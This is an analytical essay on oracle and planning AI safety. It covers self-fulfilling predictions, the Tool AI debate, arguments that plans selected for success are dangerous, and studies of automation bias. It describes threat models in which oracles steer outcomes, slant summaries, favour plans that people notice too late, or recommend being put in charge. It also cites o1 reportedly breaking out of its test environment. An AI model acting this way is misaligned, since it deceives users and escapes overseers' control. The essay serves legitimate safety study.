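Rubi and Johannes call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it chooses predictions without considering their effects. They think complete blindness is unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to train for it. They are more hopeful that a model will treat each question separately, though they don't think anyone can guarantee this or check it with current methods. In the 2024 preprint of the paper on joint scoring rules, Hudson describes the danger as a model that has seen only historical data and then operates where it knows it can influence the outcome.

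Someone who thinks the problem is manageable might reply that developers only need to be careful about credit assignment, or which outputs training rewards and penalizes. If people read a prediction and act on it, and the developer then trains the model on whether it came true, the training rewards self-fulfilling predictions. The developer can avoid this by training only on predictions that nobody saw before the result was known. The counterfactual oracle, a design meant to prevent steering, is based on this idea.

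One reply is that a sufficiently capable model could work out that predictions can fulfil themselves, even if its training included no examples. A model trained on a wide range of text would hardly need to, because that text will have covered bank runs and probably Merton's work on self-fulfilling prophecies. Careful credit assignment can't remove this knowledge, and a developer who wanted accurate forecasts of bank runs would not want to remove it.

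However, knowing that a forecast could start a bank run doesn't give a model any tendency to start one. The rejoinder succeeds only if the model has learned to pursue a good score, or something else in the world, rather than to report its estimates. Careful credit assignment removes one way the model could learn this, and the simplicity of honest reporting is some reason to think it won't learn it in another way. But we don't know how strong the tendency toward simplicity is in very capable models.

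Credit assignment is also harder than it sounds. Rubi and Johannes note that if a developer hides an answer, users who need it will probably rephrase the question and act on the answer they get. The developer then trains the model on the hidden answer, using an outcome that a nearly identical answer helped produce.

### A predictor with no model of itself

Developers might try to keep a predictor from finding out that it exists. This would not necessarily prevent self-fulfilling prophecies, because the predictor can still make them by predicting what some other reliable forecaster will say.

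In the bank-run example, suppose someone asks a predictor whether the bank will suffer a run. The predictor has learned that the newspaper's AI will publish a forecast, that depositors will read it, and that these forecasts always turn out to be right. It starts with a hypothetical published forecast of 50%, but depositors' reaction would make that figure wrong, so a reliable forecaster would not have published it. It keeps revising the hypothetical forecast, much as the newspaper revised its published one each month, until the forecast matches the chance of a run given depositors' reaction to it. This happens near 10%, so the predictor answers 10%. The same thing would happen if the predictor were itself the newspaper's AI but had not learned that it was.

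This works only if the predictor revises one part of its story to fit the others and its model of the world includes a forecaster whose predictions come true after people react to them. Neither condition requires the predictor to be aware of itself. But with some reaction functions, such as the one for the bridge, the revisions would go back and forth forever.

The commenter Bunthut gave a stranger example in response to John_Maxwell's offer. Someone asks a predictor how likely their digital records are to survive for a hundred years. The answer depends on how well they protect the records, which depends on the figure they get from a metal box on their desk. The box is the predictor itself, and the predictor has a crude theory that the box makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecies lead to the most paperclips. People who don't trust their digital storage use more paper, so the predictor concludes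 that the box will give the lowest chance of survival that would prove accurate. It then reports that figure, which makes its theory of the box true.

It is hard to explain where such an odd theory would come from, since ordinary records would hardly suggest it. A belief that some forecaster is usually right is much easier to acquire. That forecaster could also be another AI system. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask an oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as though nobody will see its own answer, but accounts for people seeing the other's. Their answers can match only at fixed points.

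### Landing on a fixed point and choosing one

The predictor that reached 10% by revising its story followed the corrections from its starting point, without comparing 10% with 90%. If it had started above 60%, it would have reached 90% instead. A predictor that chooses among fixed points compares them and selects one for some feature, such as its score. Rubi and Johannes describe a question with two self-fulfilling answers, an 80% chance of A and a 30% chance of A. An oracle that maximizes its expected score will report 80%, since that outcome is less uncertain. For an oracle that only reports its estimates, something other than expected score will determine which answer it gives.

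In practice the distinction can be unclear. In the discussion below John_Maxwell's post, Demski imagines a person who often asks a predictor what they will do and tends to follow the answer. The person becomes slightly more predictable, the predictor learns the new pattern, and the person becomes more predictable still. The predictions that work best as suggestions survive. Demski says the person and the predictor have together carried out an optimization, even though nobody set out to find those predictions. A predictor that anticipated this process might give the final answer straight away.

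Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, worked out a simple case in the same discussion. Every day a system predicts either A or B. A happens 99% of the time when the system predicts it, and B happens every time the system predicts it. The system assumes that its predictions affect nothing, and it predicts each outcome as often as it believes that outcome occurs. Kosoy sketched a proof that under broad conditions such a system ends up predicting B practically every time.

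Suppose the developer retrains the system each month on the previous month's results, and the system starts by predicting A and B equally often. B happens on every day the system predicts it and on 1% of the other days, so about 50.5% of the days in the first month are B days. The system then predicts B 50.5% of the time. The share of A predictions falls by 1% of its current value each month, so it halves roughly every six years. Kosoy's system always drifts towards the prediction that fulfils itself more reliably, even though it never compares A with B.

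B became the usual prediction because predicting it made it happen, although neither the system nor the developer preferred B. It is hard to say whether this counts as steering. An auditor therefore can't tell whether a system is choosing just by checking whether it reaches the same answer from different starting points.

Rubi and Johannes suggest that most of the fixed points that people reach will look good to those who hear the prediction, since people usually won't take an action they learn will turn out badly for them. Bank runs and market crashes are exceptions, because each person may do best by joining in even though everyone loses.

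Whether a predictor drifted to a forecast or chose it also affects what to expect on other questions. A newspaper whose forecasts drifted to 90% on bank runs may drift towards predicting calm on petrol shortages, depending on where those forecasts started and how people react. If it chose 90% because forecasts of predictable events score better, it would have the same reason to make petrol supplies, elections and prices predictable, wherever its forecasts started.

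## Oracles that output plans for people to carry out

A newspaper forecast of bank runs affects the banks only because readers react to it, and its developer might prefer that they didn't. But people who ask for a plan usually intend to follow it, so an oracle that outputs plans is supposed to have influence. How dangerous the oracle is depends largely on what selected the plan.

### The exchange over tool AI

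In a critique published in 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained that the Singularity Institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. The institute, an AI risk organization that Yudkowsky had helped to found, is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which compares routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver free to ignore it.

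Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Karnofsky's definitions of a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would maximize some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it with its likely effects and some alternatives. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from carrying out the action in nearly all software, and so could choose to build a tool. He saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive its users, since it has no instruction to maximize anything. He thought a tool with general intelligence would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

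In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky called Karnofsky's proposal a planning oracle. Karnofsky had sketched it as a short program that goes through every possible action, predicts the outcome of each and reports the action with the best score. Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps doesn't check every route. A real planning oracle would need a way to find good plans without trying them all, an understanding of what the user wants, a model of the world and a way to explain its answer. Karnofsky's sketch named these parts without saying how any would work.

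He used the Rubik's Cube to show how hard it is to search for plans. Anyone can check a solution by turning the cube, but it took about thirty years of research to produce a program that solves every position in at most 20 moves. An oracle that improves on humanity's best plans would need to be able to do research like that. Explaining a plan is also hard. If the oracle reports that a certain DNA sequence makes a protein that cures cancer, nobody may be able to confirm it by reading the sequence.

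These arguments don't show that Google Maps is dangerous, since Yudkowsky was writing about oracles that find plans people could not find themselves. Karnofsky was generalizing from software that doesn't find such plans. Whether the safety of route planners carries over to more capable systems depends on how those systems come up with their plans.

### Three ways to produce a plan

Suppose a new disease is spreading and a health minister asks for a plan to end the epidemic within sixty days.

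A searching oracle generates candidate plans, predicts what would happen if the government carried out each one, and returns the plan most likely to leave no new infections by day sixty. The oracle itself selects plans by their consequences, but only by the one named in its instructions. An epidemic ends when no one is left to infect, so deliberately infecting everybody in the first two weeks would score well. If the instructions refer to confirmed cases, closing the testing laboratories would score even better. The minister would immediately reject both plans, but a capable search might also find plans whose faults take longer to notice.

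An imitating oracle is a language model that predicts what a competent author would write. Given the minister's question under a heading such as "Advice from the chief epidemiologist", it might produce a programme of testing, isolation and vaccination, with a warning that sixty days is unrealistic. The model selects this text because it is likely, as in Carlsmith's example of GPT-3 and the business plan. But the advice it learned from was already partly selected for its consequences, because epidemiologists recommended what they thought would work and health departments dropped what had failed. These people also cared about things the minister forgot to mention, such as keeping patients alive. However, the oracle is unlikely to find a much better plan than the people it imitates could.

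The minister could also use a queried predictor, as in the earlier example of choosing a climate policy. Her staff list forty policies, and she selects the one with the highest predicted probability of stopping infections by day sixty. The predictor only has to report accurate probabilities, although some ways of scoring such conditional forecasts give it other incentives. Her staff would not list "infect everybody", and they can ask the predictor how many people would die under each policy.

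These arrangements can turn into one another. If the staff use a program to write ten million policies and keep the one with the highest predicted probability of success, they have built a searching oracle around the predictor. If the minister tells the imitating oracle that the plan it is about to write ended a similar epidemic in sixty days, it will be more likely to write a plan that could have done so. As with the searching oracle, the plan's likely consequences then affect which plan is produced, although the model is still only predicting text.

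Let s(a) be the probability that plan a would achieve the goal if people carried it out, and let π(a) be the probability that a given author would write it.

| Way of producing a plan | Which plan comes out | Where consequences do the selecting |
|---|---|---|
| Searching oracle | The plan with the largest s(a) it can find | Inside the system |
| Imitating oracle | A plan drawn with probability π(a) | In the minds and institutions of the original authors |
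| Imitating oracle told that the plan worked | A plan drawn in proportion to π(a) × s(a) | In the original authors and in the prompt |
| Queried predictor | The plan with the largest s(a) on a list that people wrote | In the person who chooses from the list |

### The argument that the search is the danger

In September 2021 Yudkowsky debated these questions with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, in online conversations that they later published. They discussed a system that makes better plans than any human could but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked how the system would select the plans it showed people. If it selected them because they would work, he did not see where the extra safety came from.

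The argument starts from the premise that hard goals need powerful plans. A plan that leaves the difficult parts to its readers is safe but useless. Yudkowsky joked that he could easily write a program that outputs the instruction to save the world. To be useful, a plan has to contain the results of difficult thinking, such as which obstacles will arise and how to get around them. In a later discussion with Yudkowsky, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, summarized the point by saying that a plan made without this kind of reasoning soon goes wrong.

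Yudkowsky suspects that people resist this premise because they switch examples. They picture a helpful AI supplying complete recipes for molecular machinery when asked how powerful it would be, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it would be. He suggests naming one specific output and asking both questions about it. In the epidemic example, a list of hygiene tips is safe but won't end the epidemic in sixty days. A design for a vaccine that spreads from person to person might, but it would be very hard to check.

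The next premise is that most plans that would achieve a hard goal are harmful in ways nobody specified. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger (2023) asks readers to imagine drawing a plan at random from all possible plans that would achieve some superhuman technological feat, such as running a fast working copy of a human brain on a computer. Short plans are more likely to be drawn than long ones. He thinks carrying out the plan would very probably kill everybody.

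One reason he gives is that achieving the feat takes knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. Another is that the plan is more likely to succeed, whatever its goal, if it includes gathering resources and removing threats. People need resources such as food, water and air, and they might interfere with the plan. The plans can therefore be dangerous even if nobody wrote them out of malice and no agent wants to carry them out.

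Raemon's LessWrong post *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* adds a reason based on counting plans. The post is a fictionalized conversation with John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, about asking an oracle to cure cancer. In it, Wentworth says that specifying a process that chooses actions for their results takes relatively little information, whereas specifying human values takes a great deal. Plans that respect human values are therefore rare among the plans that would work. A user who generates a hundred plans, hoping to throw out the bad half, may find that few or none of them are good.

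An example with invented numbers shows how the two premises fit together. Suppose one in 10,000 of the plans that human authors might write is ruthless and the rest are decent. Suppose also that ruthless plans work half the time, whether the goal is easy or hard. If the goal is easy and one decent plan in five works, a plan drawn at random from those that work has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being ruthless. If the goal is so hard that only one decent plan in a million works, the chance is 98%. It rises because requiring success removes nearly all the decent plans, even though the human authors are no more ruthless than before.

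This calculation assumes that ruthless plans keep working when decent ones fail. If the harder goal ruled out both kinds equally, the chance of a ruthless plan would be one in 10,000. The assumption seems reasonable for goals that other people would oppose, such as dominating an industry. It is less obvious for a problem in chemistry, where taking over a country's laboratories might help, but someone would still have to find the right molecule.

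The argument's conclusion is that a plan selected because it would work is dangerous no matter who carries it out. Yudkowsky compares a powerful planner to an imaginary time machine that emits whatever output will lead to the most paperclips. The machine has no mind or desires, but its outputs could still be lethal, because some actions that would lead to more paperclips would also kill people. Putting a person in between doesn't obviously help. If a superintelligent system designs a dangerous DNA sequence, it makes little difference whether the system sends it to a laboratory or a person copies it into an email.

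Nate Soares, who moderated the debate, expected some readers to object that describing a plan is different from executing it. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that a program that only describes plans is one line of code away from one that executes them. Ngo suggested a planner that only solves hypothetical problems. Yudkowsky thought this might be somewhat safer, but that the same planner would become dangerous as soon as somebody gave it the real world as its hypothetical problem.

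The conclusion is too strong if "whoever carries it out" includes people who would recognize a bad plan. Shah argues that a plan carried out by people can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for them to realize where it leads. Requiring people to carry out the plans would then raise the level of intelligence at which an oracle becomes dangerous, perhaps by enough to matter. Yudkowsky replied that this doesn't help significantly if the plans are powerful enough to save the world. They disagree partly about how well people notice harmful plans, which is an empirical question.

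### Whether imitation is an exception

The random-plan argument applies better to an oracle that searches for plans than to one that imitates people. People don't draw plans at random from all possible texts, so a model that imitates them starts from π(a). Epidemic plans that involve killing people are rare under π(a) because people take into account values that a search for s(a) leaves out.

Bensinger argues that the problem returns if imitating systems become capable of superhuman feats. A system can model people without being like a person, just as a weather program can model clouds without being like a cloud. He expects most successful imitators of humans to work by an alien process that is perhaps good at much else too. Yudkowsky similarly told Ngo that if developers want a text predictor to acquire fully general abilities by predicting text about deep reasoning, it does not help that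 the system is a predictor.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* objects to the comparison between trained systems and random samples. The commenter argues that gradient descent favours simple solutions, so one should at least imagine a sample from the simple networks that fit the data. That correction is fair, but the simplest process that predicts people very well still may or may not resemble a person.

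An imitating oracle seems safest when its users want what good human authors could already have written. If the minister asks for something no epidemiologist has ever achieved, the model has few decent examples to imitate, and telling it that the plan worked pushes it towards whatever would have succeeded. In the example with invented numbers, the same authors were a good source of plans for the easy goal but a bad one for the hard goal.

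### Chess and the scope of the search

Ngo's best-known objection appears in the comments on Raemon's post. He suggests replacing "cure cancer" throughout the argument with other tasks, such as beating a chess grandmaster, writing a Shakespeare-level poem, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company or taking over the galaxy. The argument's structure stays the same, but it clearly fails for chess, since chess programs search very hard for winning moves and have never harmed anyone. Ngo is willing to concede that the argument works for taking over the galaxy, but its supporters still have to explain why curing cancer is more like that than like winning at chess.

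Several commenters replied that a chess program is safe because it considers only legal moves, models only the board, and has a goal the programmer can state exactly. An oracle that knew about the outside world and looked for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster might suggest something other than good chess moves. One commenter imagines it telling the player to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realizes that the player knows about his affair and loses on purpose.

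The Madrid example shows that the danger of a search depends on what it covers as well as how hard the goal is. Beating a grandmaster is equally hard in both cases, but only one search includes the grandmaster's private life. This suggests that the minister could use a searching oracle more safely in the epidemic by asking it to search only for molecules that bind to the virus, and letting doctors test the results. People would still have to decide how to make and distribute the drug, and those decisions might determine whether the epidemic ends in time.

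Yudkowsky accepts that narrow searches can be safer. He told Ngo that he would be extremely interested if someone could save the world just by producing a machine-checkable proof. But he knew of no proof that would do this, and he expected the first systems capable of sufficiently important work not to be narrow. He compared the problem to building a system that drives red cars well but cannot drive blue ones. Such a system is possible, but training a system to drive red cars would normally produce one that can drive blue cars too.

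Ngo doubts that doing science and taking over the world are as similar as red and blue cars. Evolution shaped people to survive and compete, and gave them little direct practice at mathematics. A person who can do groundbreaking science is therefore also good at pursuing goals, but a machine trained on scientific questions might be much better at science than at seizing power. He accepts that a highly agentic AI would probably behave badly on almost any task. He wants to know how agentic the first system able to do a given task would have to be, and we can learn little about that from the misbehaviour of far more agentic systems.

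In 2021 Ngo cited GPT-3 as some evidence for his view, because it could reason somewhat without being very agentic. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 relied on many memorized shallow patterns and that more capable systems would work differently. Later models have shown more initiative. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The supplement argues that AIs tend to behave more like agents as companies train them to be more effective.

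Such cases are evidence against the hope that capable models will remain passive under the training that companies actually use. They are weaker evidence about Ngo's original question, since companies are trying to make their models agentic, as noted on the same page. Answering that question would require training a comparably capable model only to predict or explain, then checking whether it showed the same initiative.

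### Scoring plans for safety and clarity

A designer can score plans on more than whether they work. Ngo suggested building systems whose primary aim is to produce plans with certain properties, not just certain outcomes. For example, the minister's oracle could subtract points for each expected death, each law the plan breaks and each page needed to explain it.

This would eliminate the plan to infect everybody, but a strong search will sacrifice whatever the score leaves out. If the score counts infections and deaths but not freedom, the best plan might be to lock every household indoors under armed guard and deliver their food. Stuart Armstrong discusses this problem in *Tools versus agents*, where he also considers letting people choose from a list of plans. A superintelligent tool asked to prevent human suffering might list thousands of ways to kill or lobotomize everyone before it listed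 anything acceptable. Armstrong thinks such a list would still be useful because it would show the designers what they had got wrong.

He worries more about how the oracle describes its plans. Even if an efficient plan would kill all humans, its text might only list instructions such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a certain politician. People would have to judge the plan from the oracle's summary, so the oracle needs a standard for good summaries, which is almost as hard to specify as human values. If a good summary is one that people will later agree was accurate, then the summary of a plan that ends with rewiring people's minds to agree would score perfectly.

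Yudkowsky finds a similar problem in the requirement that plans be understandable. He adapts an example from the commenter Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle reports that death is certain and near, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which ends the disease at no expense. A false report may score best if the oracle is scored only on how good the outcome is. Rewarding accuracy as well may lead the oracle to favour self-fulfilling reports, like the newspaper's forecast of a bank run.

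However, this failure requires a system that chooses its report based on how the report will affect the patient. Karnofsky's tool calculates the best action first and then describes it. A commenter in the thread *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* says of the same example that a tool would tend to choose its answer separately from how to present it. A designer could keep these choices separate by measuring clarity without predicting anyone's reaction, for instance by limiting the number of steps and requiring a source for each claim. These measures are crude, and a plan could satisfy them and still mislead, but they don't reward the oracle for making readers believe something.

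Imperfect safety scores can also help. If a designer's list of forbidden harms removes 99% of the ruthless plans in the invented example, the chance of a ruthless plan for the hard goal falls from 98% to about 33%, which is still far too high. For a goal where one in a thousand decent plans works, the chance falls from about 5% to about 0.05%. A safety score might therefore be good enough for planning a hospital timetable even if it is far too weak for saving the world.

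### Whether following an oracle makes it an agent

A powerful agent is worrying because it adapts its outputs to get the same result despite what people do, as a chess program does when it replies to each defence with a different attack. Leaving aside predictions that affect their own truth, an oracle that selects answers because they are true would give the same answer whether its reader intended to follow it, ignore it or do the opposite. People sometimes argue that an oracle is as much an agent as any robot once somebody follows its advice, but this overlooks that difference.

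The test is harder to apply to plans than to facts, because "would work" can mean that a plan would succeed if people carried it out faithfully, or that it would succeed given what people would actually do after the oracle displayed it. Suppose plan A has a 90% chance of ending the epidemic if the government follows it exactly, but is so unpleasant that the minister has only a 20% chance of seeing it through, and it fails if she stops. Plan B has a 60% chance, and nobody would want to stop it. An oracle that assumes faithful execution recommends A, while one that predicts what will happen after it displays a plan gives A an 18% chance and recommends B.

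The second oracle gives more realistic advice, and a sensible human adviser would also consider what the minister is willing to do. But its method favors plans that people won't stop, either because the plans are good or because nobody sees the harm in time. Armstrong notes that such an oracle would never propose killing people one by one by name, since its users would become suspicious after the first two deaths. It would propose only plans that nobody stops until it is too late. He concludes that a superintelligent tool might be only slightly safer than an agent. This conclusion applies much less to an oracle that assumes people will carry out its plans faithfully.

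Ngo's summary of the debate makes a similar distinction. He says a system that works out the best plan for a hypothetical situation does consequentialist reasoning, meaning it reasons about which actions lead to which results. It becomes a consequentialist only if it uses that skill to choose what to say. The distinction seems right, but it matters more for some dangers than for others. An oracle that doesn't choose its words for their effect has no reason to hide a plan's faults, but the plan may still have them.

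For some questions, the answer is an agent. Someone who asks an oracle what code to put in a robot, and installs the answer, has a robot that acts on its own. A commenter on Raemon's post argues that this will be common for hard problems, because a full plan would have to cover every way things might turn out. A research plan with twenty experiments in sequence, each with three possible results, would need instructions for about 3.5 billion possible sequences of results. The instruction "run this AI and let it respond to the results" is far shorter.

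On this view, an oracle asked for a sufficiently hard plan can do only four things. It can report that it found no plan, run out of time or memory, recommend running another reasoning system, or ask its users to report back after each step so that it can choose the next. The first two are useless. If it recommends another system, people need to make sure that system is safe, and if it directs every step, calling it an oracle provides little reassurance. The commenter allows that very fast trial and error might be enough to cure cancer. People can also fill gaps in a plan with their own judgement, which makes short plans more useful than this argument suggests.

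### Why tools tend to become agents

Even if plan-outputting oracles are safer than agents, people may not keep using them as oracles. Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tool AIs economically because users want results more than advice.

Keeping a person in the process also limits its speed. If approving each decision takes a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times faster. In Gwern's example, human oversight accounts for half of a trading program's delay, so a faster program can at most double the speed of trading. As programs improve, people may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, Gwern reports, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

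Yudkowsky had made the related observation in 2012 that most software acts without user approval, disputing Karnofsky's claim that giving suggestions is the natural way for software to work. For example, a car stabilizes itself on a bend without first showing the driver a proposal.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent. A system learns faster if it can decide which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem. A medical trial that adjusts its design as results come in can often reach a conclusion with fewer patients than one with a fixed design. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must perform at least as well as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only answer questions. Gwern acknowledges that the proof assumes the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

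This part of the argument covers very different kinds of action. Choosing which part of a document to read more closely is an action in Gwern's sense, but it doesn't give a system any way to affect a government. An oracle could gain much of the advantage by controlling its own computation, without acting on the outside world. Language models also gained much of their capability from learning to predict fixed collections of text, so acting in the world isn't the only route to intelligence. The economic half of the argument is stronger. As Yudkowsky and Soares say, AI companies are making their models into agents because users want agents.

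An oracle's own plans could also lead people to give it more control. In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong observes that a good plan makes the best use of its users' resources, and that the AI is one of those resources. An oracle that searches for plans may therefore find that the best way to end the epidemic is for the government to put the oracle in charge of the response. It could recommend this without wanting power, because the plan scores well, and the minister might agree for the same reason.

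*LLMs as a planning overhang* concludes that restricting agents while promoting language models as planning tools could increase the danger. The first agents would be able to use those models to plan, so it might be better to develop agents sooner. This argument depends on people building agents anyway, and the recommendation would be a serious mistake if restrictions could have delayed them for long.

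### Which planners are agentic planners

Carlsmith's definition covers systems that use models of the world to make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives. The minister and the queried predictor together meet this definition, as any government with good advisers would, but the predictor alone does not, because it reports probabilities and the minister does the planning.

The imitating oracle does not necessarily meet it either, for the reason Carlsmith gave about GPT-3, unless training has produced a planner inside the oracle that chooses words based on what they will lead readers to do.

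The searching oracle is hard to classify. If it selects whatever display will lead the minister to end the epidemic, it is an agentic planner. If it ranks plans on the assumption that people carry them out exactly, it is more like the route planner, which Carlsmith's definition doesn't clearly include or exclude. This second kind of oracle uses a model of the world to make plans, but it would print the same plan even if it knew the minister would throw it away. Its search may still involve planning on a smaller scale, since a capable program has to decide which possibilities to examine next. Gwern warns that such planning could itself lead to dangerous sub-goals.

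So a searching oracle might fall outside Carlsmith's definition and still recommend infecting the whole country. But if the minister started to carry out the plan and then stopped, the oracle would not have prepared for that and would not try to prevent it. An agentic planner with the goal of ending the epidemic by day sixty would have allowed for her change of mind when it chose what to tell her.

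## How well people check the advice they follow

The safety case for a plan-outputting oracle relies on people refusing bad plans, as the minister who wanted to end an epidemic in sixty days would refuse to infect everybody. To refuse a bad plan for the right reasons, she has to understand what it tells her to do and foresee what would follow. She also needs an alternative, time to think and enough freedom from pressure to say no. Researchers have studied some of these conditions much more than others. Most of the relevant experiments involve doctors and diagnoses, and very few involve plans.

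### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In a 2025 study, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six fictitious patients. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI, and they could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* puts the difference at 14 percentage points after adjustment. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without checking it properly.

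The average probably understates the harm per error, since half of the cases had no errors. But the trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference may come from correct advice helping.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both how often doctors resisted wrong advice from an AI and how often they accepted right advice. In the study, 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then looked at an AI's answer and its sources, and then answered again. Over 736 decisions, they changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors who were right at first kept their answer about 65% of the time when the AI was wrong, and doctors who were wrong at first switched to the right answer about 64% of the time when the AI was right.

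Some professionals are better at checking advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which an AI made 5,264 predictions for pathologists and got 120 of them wrong. The researchers counted only 12 cases in which a pathologist did worse by adopting one of its errors.

Having the tissue images must have helped the pathologists check the advice, but being able to see the evidence doesn't always help enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced radiologists' from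 79.7% to 19.8%.

People also ignore a lot of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested 70 clinicians who used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis, but *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

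A trial in real clinics found no sign that doctors were copying a chatbot. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is some evidence against blind copying, but the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

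People can reject advice often and still check it badly, because the advice they reject may be correct. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode an AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI had been correct in about two thirds of those. Across the four interfaces tested, the interface changed how willing people were to follow the AI, but not how well they could tell when it was wrong. With one interface, they followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the incorrect advice. With another, they followed 77.4% of the correct advice and overrode 35.4% of the incorrect advice.

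A checker who catches about two-thirds of bad plans is a useful safeguard when such plans are rare but a very weak one when they are common. In the earlier example with invented numbers, 98% of the plans that would achieve a very hard goal were ruthless. Suppose the minister accepts every decent plan and refuses 65% of ruthless ones, the same rate at which the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study kept their right answers. About 95% of the plans she accepts are still ruthless. For the easier goal, where about 5% of the working plans were ruthless, her check lowers the share to less than 2%. The doctors' rate may not carry over to ministers and plans.

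### Understanding a plan and foreseeing its effects

An oracle could explain its plan and cite sources, which should make the plan easier to check. Chanda and colleagues asked the doctors in their study whether each source supported the AI's answer, and these judgements strongly affected what the doctors did next.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support the AI |
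|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor at first wrong: doctor switched | 93 of 121 | 17 of 50 |
| AI wrong, doctor at first right: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 | 23 of 25 |

The doctors were sensible to read the sources, since the AI was right much more often when its sources seemed to support its answer. The check failed when a wrong answer looked well sourced. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and the questions there may have been harder, so the citations may not explain the whole difference.

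Other evidence suggests that explanations can help people judge advice but can also mislead them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Digital Health Insights describes an MIT study in which ordinary readers found AI answers to medical questions more thorough and easier to understand than doctors' answers, and preferred them even when they were wrong. But *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that when researchers varied the quality of an AI's justifications for moral advice, people seldom adopted the badly justified advice.

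A reader can understand every step of a plan and still misjudge what it will do. The closest thing to a direct test of this comes from research proposals. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), reviewers judged research ideas from language models and human experts, then judged the results after researchers carried the ideas out. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that effectiveness scores for the AI ideas fell from 6.00 before execution to 4.13 afterwards, while scores for the human ideas went from 4.83 to 4.78.

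The researchers who carried out the ideas changed only details of the experiments, so poor execution is unlikely to explain the fall. The reviewers had often assumed that a proposed method would work, and found its weaknesses only when they saw results. This suggests that experts overrated the AI's ideas when they had only read them. It doesn't show that the AI's ideas were worse than the human ones, because the final difference between them was not statistically significant. Overrating the ideas did little harm here because they were safe and people could test them.

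### Having an alternative, and time to use it

People seem reluctant to reject an AI's advice, even though they could do so without having a better plan. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people answered questions with or without advice from a model that was usually wrong. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, people without the AI admitted ignorance 44% of the time and were right 27% of the time. People with the AI admitted ignorance 3% of the time and were right 9% of the time. Paying them for accuracy raised these figures only to 8% and 16%. Some participants must have given up answers they would have got right on their own.

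These were short tests with strangers' questions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at what people do with questions from their own lives. The study was led by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from a week in December 2025, looking for signs that users were handing over their judgement, acquiring false beliefs or letting the AI decide what they should do.

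Some users asked for the exact text of romantic messages, including emojis, and how many hours to wait before sending them. Others consulted the AI before almost everything they did, and either had no other source of support or dismissed friends, family and therapists as inadequate. About one conversation in 5,500 showed signs that a user had acted on the AI's words against their own values. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Signs that a user had adopted a false belief were more common, at about one in 2,100, and most of these users expressed no regret.

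These rates are low, especially when people use Claude to write software. Less than 1% of software conversations carried at least a moderate risk, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The researchers could only see regret that users expressed in the same conversation, so they think the true rates are higher. They also found that users gave the riskier conversations more approval than average. Training a model on that approval could select for answers that people don't check.

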